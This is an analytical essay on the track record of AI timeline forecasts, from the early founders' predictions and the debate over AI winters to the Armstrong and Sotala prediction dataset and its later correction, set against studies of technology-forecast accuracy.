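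Anthropic came closer to a forecast in March 2025, when it told the US government that it expected AI with the intellectual abilities of Nobel Prize winners in most fields by late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* points out that readers can't tell how probable the company thought this was. "We expect" suggests a probability above 50%, but some of Amodei's other statements were more hesitant.

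### Holding doubters to the same standard

In the Redwood Research article, written in late 2025, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt expected events to clearly refute Anthropic's prediction by mid-2027. He thought that by early 2027 AI might make research engineering at leading companies about twice as fast, and would succeed more often than not at tasks that take a skilled engineer a full working day.

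Greenblatt's forecast for day-long tasks could still come true. OpenAI's reported success rate on four-to-eight-hour tasks was well below 50% in October, but had more than doubled since March. His forecast of the overall effect on research looks too low. According to Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Greenblatt expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, well below the 1.7 that the AI Futures Project derived from METR's report. His main prediction remains open until mid-2027.

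Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, was more sceptical. In an October 2025 interview quoted by Longterm Wiki (2025), he complained of "over-prediction going on in the industry". He expected useful agents to take about a decade and said the time would be spent "actually making it work".

Karpathy's standard was an agent that people would hire as they would an employee or an intern, so his date can be compared directly with OpenAI's. He was too pessimistic by about nine years if OpenAI's agents count as interns, but his forecast could still be right if an intern has to learn on the job and work reliably without supervision. He mentioned missing abilities, including continual learning, but didn't say how well an agent would have to perform to count as working. Doubters can therefore choose a convenient interpretation later as easily as OpenAI can. A forecast that agents would still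 fail at a particular job in 2030 would have been much easier to check.

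## What do historians and evaluators conclude about the accuracy of AI timelines?

Karpathy's complaint about over-prediction is nearly as old as AI research. The usual history of the field is that researchers repeatedly promised thinking machines, failed to deliver them and lost their funding. Many people conclude from this that today's predicted dates for human-level AI are probably too early as well.

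### Histories of broken promises

Pamela McCorduck, a writer who knew many of AI's founders, based *Machines Who Think* (1979) largely on interviews. *McCorduck's Machines Who Think after Twenty-Five Years* (Mirowski, 2003) draws on her interviews with J. C. Shaw, and her memoir, *This Could Be Important*, describes one with Allen Newell. Daniel Crevier, an engineer and entrepreneur, also interviewed researchers for his 1993 history, *AI*. Nilsson wrote *The Quest for Artificial Intelligence* (2010) as an "insider" after fifty years in the field.

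Historians and evaluators agree that AI's founders expected too much too soon. Muehlhauser quotes Crevier's judgement that at the end of the 1970s the intelligent machine "seemed no closer than at the end of the 1960s". In McCorduck's account, Danny Hillis recalled that the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) was growing explosively in 1974, and that he wondered if general intelligence could be far off. A few years later, he saw that the methods behind the laboratory's simple demonstrations did not work on larger problems.

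Garvey (2018) points out that most histories of AI come from insiders and developers, usually with a narrowly American perspective. Many of these insiders were nonetheless open about their failures. In a passage reproduced by Technology's Stories, Moravec says that researchers were caught in "a web of increasing exaggeration" because their first promises to the Defense Department's research agency were much too optimistic. People rarely invent admissions like this, so the basic conclusion that the founders were too optimistic is well supported. Interviews are less reliable on exactly what someone expected and when, as Minsky's later account of his own views showed.

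### Which hype, and how much?

Muehlhauser's 2016 review was meant to help a funder decide whether to discount current forecasts because of past ones. He read or skimmed several histories, then tracked down the original versions of many of the predictions. He places the peak of AI hype between 1956 and 1973. He agrees that the best-known forecasters were far too optimistic, but thinks people often exaggerate how optimistic they were.

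American Heritage, for example, writes that Simon promised machines would be able to do any human work by 1985. Simon made the prediction in 1960 with a twenty-year deadline, so the year should be 1980. The magazine probably counted from 1965, when he reprinted the passage in a book. It also leaves out his discussion of the jobs people would keep.

The original is hardly more accurate as a forecast, however. *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, by the historian Thomas Haigh in Communications of the ACM, quotes another of Simon's statements from 1960, that in "much less than 25 years" people would have the technical capability to substitute machines for "any and all human functions in organizations". The retelling gets the date and context wrong, but not how wrong the forecast was. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) attributes the early hype to a few prominent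 people, but finds that the most visible predictions consistently underestimated how hard perception and common sense would be.

More surprisingly, Muehlhauser thinks that few people in the 1980s expected human-level AI soon, and that the excitement was about products such as expert systems. The AI industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988, mainly by selling these systems. One of them, R1, configured computer orders for the Digital Equipment Corporation and was saving it about $40 million a year by 1986. Crevier remembered thinking at the time that broad AI might still be many years away.

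Muehlhauser also found only three published predictions of human-level AI made between 1971 and 1992 in a collection of 65. Two were by Moravec and one by the AI researcher David Waltz, and all three extrapolated from computing power. This is weaker evidence than the recollections because Muehlhauser considers the collection unrepresentative and found several predictions missing from it.

If he is right, the history of AI contains one large wave of failed predictions about human-level machines, not two. Investors in the 1980s were wrong about how well expert systems would sell and how much they would cost to maintain, but those errors were not a second failure to predict human-level AI.

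Muehlhauser also thinks he might well have believed the optimists at the time if he had studied the question for less than 15 hours, mostly by talking to people like Simon and Minsky. After more than 40 hours, he thinks he would probably have ended up closer to Shannon and Pierce. He admits this estimate is uncertain because he already knew who had turned out to be right. But the sceptical arguments were in print by 1965, so a careful reader could have found them without hindsight. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) examined five well-known cases in detail in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, and Dreyfus again did better than the researchers who had planned the field's founding workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956.

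### Was there a first AI winter?

Historians disagree about what happened after the early predictions failed. Popular accounts describe an AI winter from 1974 to 1980, but Nilsson called 1975 to 1985 "boomtimes", and Haigh argues that this first winter never happened.

Haigh's best evidence is the growth of SIGART, the AI interest group of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main American society for computer scientists. SIGART had 1,241 members when the Lighthill report appeared in 1973, about twice as many as in 1969. By mid-1978 it had 3,500, after growing about 23% a year through what were supposedly the worst years. The whole ACM grew by less than half between 1969 and 1978. Haigh also found that the phrase "artificial intelligence" became steadily more common in books during the 1970s.

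Membership reflects interest rather than funding, since joining a society costs far less than running a laboratory. Haigh accepts that a few leading laboratories may have suffered. Their staff and graduates gave the speeches and wrote the memoirs, which would explain why people in the field remember a winter even though most researchers may not have noticed one at the time.

Haigh also doubts that failed predictions caused the cuts that did happen. In 1973 Congress barred the Defense Department's research agency from funding work without a direct military use, out of concern about military influence on universities during the Vietnam War. In Britain, according to Haigh, the research council commissioned Lighthill specifically to justify withdrawing money from Donald Michie's laboratory in Edinburgh. Haigh does think an expert-systems bubble burst in the 1980s, and in a later column for Communications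 of the ACM he describes the two-decade slump that followed as the real AI winter.

A loss of funding does not prove that the predictions before it were wrong, although people often treat it as proof. Budgets can shrink for reasons unrelated to accuracy, and Simon's predictions were wrong whether or not anyone cut a budget.

Money probably affected what researchers were willing to predict. Early AI needed expensive computers and had few commercial uses, so in Haigh's view the field's health depended on persuading a few rich sponsors that spectacular success was close. Jenny Andersson, a historian of futurology, argues more generally in *The Future of the World* (2018) that postwar forecasters used their methods to influence the future as well as to predict it. Some forecasters say this openly. The National Academies' *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) states that a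 forecast can succeed without being accurate, and that it matters more whether people can act on it.

Historians have mostly had to work with dates that people chose to attract money, which are poor evidence of when those people expected a machine to exist. A funder could still have learned something from an exaggerated date about which laboratories were ambitious.

### Ninety-five predictions

In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) tried to assess AI predictions using data rather than anecdotes. They drew on a search of literature published since 1950, which two researchers had carried out for the Singularity Institute (later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI), an organisation concerned with advanced AI. The search found 257 predictions about AI, of which 95 gave some kind of date for a machine with roughly human abilities.

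Armstrong reduced each of the 95 predictions to a single year. He took the midpoint when a forecaster gave a range, and the stated year when a forecaster gave it even odds. He left the date unchanged when a prediction was about something slightly below or above human level. He had to guess what some predictions meant. For example, "within thirty years" could mean a range with a midpoint fifteen years away or a deadline thirty years away.

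The median of Armstrong's dates was 2030. AI Impacts later applied a different rule to an edited version of the collection. Its *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* records the year from which each statement implied that AI was more likely than not to exist, which gave a median of 2037. Armstrong's rule still gave 2030 for the edited version, so the seven-year difference came entirely from the choice of rule.

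Armstrong and Sotala then tested two popular beliefs. One is that forecasters always predict AI in 15 to 25 years, which is soon enough to sound important but too far off for anyone to hold them to it. Armstrong and Sotala found that 34 of the 95 predictions (36%) put AI 16 to 25 years away. If the predictions had been spread evenly over the next fifty years, a ten-year range would have contained 20% of them. Forecasters therefore seem to favour this range, but nearly two-thirds of the predictions fell outside it.

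Forecasters could keep predicting that AI is the same number of years away, decade after decade, without ignoring the evidence. Someone who thinks AI has a 3.4% chance of arriving in any given year will see about a 50% chance of it arriving within twenty years. If nothing happens for a decade, they can reasonably give the same answer again. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* makes this point, though it still counts repeated answers as some evidence that people weren't learning from events.

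The other belief is that forecasters expect AI just before their own deaths, in time to be saved by it. Armstrong and Sotala could estimate a life expectancy for 55 of the predictions, and only 12 (22%) fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death. If the belief were true, young forecasters would also predict much longer waits than old ones, but AI Impacts found a correlation of −0.017 between age and predicted wait, practically zero.

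Armstrong and Sotala's best-remembered finding was that experts' predictions looked just like everyone else's. They had expected this because psychologists have found that experts do well at repeated tasks with quick feedback, and nobody forecasting human-level AI had ever seen a prediction come true. Armstrong and Sotala also distinguished progress that needs only steady work, which people predict fairly well, from progress that needs a new idea, such as proving the Riemann hypothesis. In late 2025, Metaculus users expected a proof in 2059, and it came in November 2026.

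### A misread column and a small circle

Armstrong and Sotala's comparison between experts and non-experts was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that their published spreadsheet had no column for expertise. Another column recorded whether a prediction *relied on* expert authority, and it had the same 62 to 33 split that they had reported for experts and non-experts. An expert who gave an argument or a model could therefore be counted as a non-expert. Good, Moravec and Kurzweil were each counted in both groups. Brad Darrach, the *Life* journalist who reported Minsky's disputed "three to eight years", was counted as an expert.

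Armstrong and Sotala agreed that they had made the error, and Armstrong regrouped the predictions. The table combines his percentages with AI Impacts' median dates.

| Group | Predicted AI in 10–25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years | Median date, predictions since 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on artificial general intelligence | 54% | 8% | 2033 |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% | 2051 |
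| Futurists | 47% | 20% | 2030 |
| Others | 13% | 50% | 2101 |

The groups now look quite different, although the medians for futurists and others are each based on only six predictions. The difference doesn't show that experts know more, because people who think general AI is close have more reason to work on it. The early dates in the top row may therefore reflect who joins the field more than what they learn there.

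The mistake has spread more widely than the correction. Nine years after Grace's article, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, calls the record of AI forecasters "underwhelming" and repeats the claim that expert predictions are indistinguishable from those of non-experts.

Muehlhauser found another weakness in the collection of 65 predictions that remained after AI Impacts removed duplicates and summaries of surveys. About 70% of them came from three sources. Five were by the earliest AI scientists, 18 by a close group of futurists who had met mostly through mailing lists in the 1990s, and 23 by people whom the blogger Alexander Kruel interviewed in 2011 and 2012. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, belonged to the futurist group, and MIRI had created the website that published most of the interviews. The searchers seem to have collected the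 predictions that were easiest for people in their circle to find. The futurists had also argued with one another for years, so their 18 predictions were not independent.

Public predictions may also be a biased sample of opinion, because people with exciting views have more reason to publish them. AI Impacts compared public predictions with surveys of similar people and found that survey respondents gave dates roughly a decade later, though only about half of the surveys showed a clear difference. Similarly, all six predictions in the collection from before 1980 expected AI in under thirty years, whereas respondents to Michie's 1972 survey were less optimistic than those in most surveys since 2005.

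### Why the failures all look too optimistic

Fifteen of the 95 predictions had already failed by 2012. Armstrong and Sotala noticed that the number of years between each prediction and its forecast date had much the same spread in this group as in the rest, and inferred that newer predictions probably had the same flaws.

AI Impacts objects that failed predictions are not a fair sample of all past predictions. If equal numbers of people in 1980, 1990 and 2000 had predicted AI in ten, twenty and thirty years, six of these nine groups of predictions would have failed by the end of 2010: all three from 1980, the ten-year and twenty-year ones from 1990, and the ten-year one from 2000. Ten-year predictions would make up half of the failures but only a third of all the predictions. Short predictions fail sooner, so they are overrepresented among failures even if people's forecasting habits never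 change.

The same problem affects the histories. Until human-level AI arrives, events can show that a predicted date was too early, but not that it was too late. A 1970 prediction that it would take two hundred years may be badly wrong, but nobody can judge it yet. Every failed forecast of human-level AI is therefore necessarily too optimistic. The founders were still wrong about their own dates, but a list of such failures can't show that forecasters in general lean towards optimism. Half of Armstrong and Sotala's 95 dates were for 2030 or later, so they can't be judged yet either.

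Milestones that machines have already reached are a fairer test, because we can see both the forecasts that were too early and those that were too late. Piet Hut's forecast of a hundred years for Go was also wrong, because machines mastered the game much sooner.

### Are AI forecasts worse than others?

Forecasters miss dates for all kinds of technology. Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, tested nine attributes of a forecast and found that only the method and how far ahead the forecaster looked had a significant effect on accuracy. Methods based on measurements were best at predicting when an event would happen. Forecasts from experts had the highest number of events that eventually happened.

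A forecast counted as successful if the actual wait for the event was within 30% of the predicted wait. For example, a forecast made in 2000 for 2010 succeeded if the event happened between 2007 and 2013. By this rule, about 38% to 39% of forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded, but only 14% of longer ones did, even though longer forecasts had wider margins.

The table applies the same rule to six AI forecasts.

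| Forecast | Years that count as success | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Turing, 1950: computers do well at the imitation game by 2000 | 1985–2015 | About 2025. The forecast was too early. |
| Simon and Newell, 1957: a computer is chess champion by 1967 | 1964–1970 | 1997. The forecast was too early. |
| RAND panel, 1964: a machine scores above 150 on IQ tests in 1990 | 1982–1998 | The 2020s. The forecast was too early. |
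| Kurzweil, 1990: a computer is chess champion in 1998 | 1996–2000 | 1997. The forecast succeeded. |
| AI researchers, 2016: AI matches the best Putnam entrants in 2050 | 2040–2060 | 2025. The forecast was too late. |
| Japanese experts, 2019: AI generates natural text, images and sound in 2027 | 2025–2029 | By 2023. The forecast was too late. |

These six cases were not randomly sampled, but are well known, so the one success among them can't be used to estimate a success rate. But if only one in seven long-range technology forecasts succeeds, AI forecasts would have to fail almost always to be unusually inaccurate. Fye and colleagues even found that forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than others, though they could not explain why.

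They also found that forecasters were as likely to expect an event too late as too early. The AI forecasts in the table also err in both directions, but the three that were too early were all made before 1970, and the two that were too late were made after 2015. A rough balance over seventy years is of little use to a planner if the forecasts made at any given time all err in the same direction.

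Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, reached a much more favorable result. They took 81 forecasts for 2020 from five sources published in the 1990s or 2000, including a magazine article, a think-tank report and a novel. Ten senior US Army scientists judged whether each technology existed in any country as a tested prototype, a product on sale or a system in use, with partial credit for technologies that existed in part. The average score was 0.76.

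Much of the gap between 76% and 14% could come from the scoring rules. If someone predicted in 1996 that a weapon would exist in 2020, and it went on sale in 2004, Kott and Perconti would give the forecast full marks. Fye and colleagues would count it as a failure, because the weapon arrived sixteen years early and their rule allows an error of about seven. Kott and Perconti also left out statements that were too vague to judge, and rewrote "it is possible" as "will be available by 2020", which could make a cautious writer look bolder or more mistaken than they were.

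Their comparison of technologies is more useful because the same judges applied the same standard throughout. Forecasts about sensing, computing and communication averaged 0.87, compared with 0.65 for weapons, vehicles and protection. Albright had found a similar advantage for computing in Kahn and Wiener's list. AI is hard to assign to either group. A driverless scout vehicle, for example, which most of the Army judges thought already existed, has to process information and also survive rough ground.

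Kott and Perconti give an even higher figure, 89%, for forecasts that pointed to areas where research had advanced and was still active. That standard is too generous. Research can stay active for decades because the technology still doesn't work, so an old forecast of fusion power would count as correct.

Kott and Perconti acknowledge a larger gap in their method, which is that they did not count important technologies that had appeared by 2020 but that none of the five sources had predicted. They consider such omissions as serious as false predictions. Japan's 2010 survey had an omission of this kind, since none of its topics mentioned artificial intelligence, two years before neural networks transformed image recognition. Checking the accuracy of the listed topics would not reveal it. Kott and Perconti (2025) nevertheless tell NATO planners in *How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?*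 that accuracy is "respectably high", at 76% or better.

### What "inaccurate" can mean

Most of these evaluations measure whether a predicted event happened, or whether it happened on time. Forecasters can be right about both and still mislead people who rely on them.

AI timelines can put milestones in the wrong order. The RAND panel expected household robots slightly before a machine with a very high IQ score, but language models reached the score while robots still struggled with laundry. Getting the order wrong can do more harm than predicting milestones too early. A government that prepares for milestones in the predicted order wastes some time if they all arrive ten years late, but it may spend its money retraining the wrong workers if AI learns to write essays and programs before it can fold clothes.

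A forecaster can also name the right year and misunderstand what the milestone means. Kurzweil's chess forecast was off by one year, but the early researchers who expected a champion program to reveal the principles of intelligence would have learned nothing from knowing the date. Gordon and Helmer's IQ question had a similar weakness, because a machine can score above 150 without being the most significant intelligence on earth. Dreyfus made the opposite mistake of overestimating what a milestone requires when he argued that good chess depended on a background awareness that programmers could not reproduce.

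Audiences, more than forecasters, are responsible for errors in how forecasts are remembered. People repeat Simon's promises and the disputed Minsky quotation but forget Shannon's caution. Haigh adds that forecasters in other areas of computing, such as graphics and databases, were also too optimistic in the same period, but few people remember the delays because computers eventually surpassed the predictions.

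More recently, forecasters have also underestimated AI progress. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) says that AI has "consistently surprised experts for over a decade", and cites the forecasts for MATH and the sudden rise in FrontierMath scores. But the people who forecast 2025's benchmark results were close on FrontierMath and too optimistic about SWE-bench Verified. Considering only the underestimates will lead people to move every new date earlier, while considering only Simon's failed predictions will lead them to move it later.
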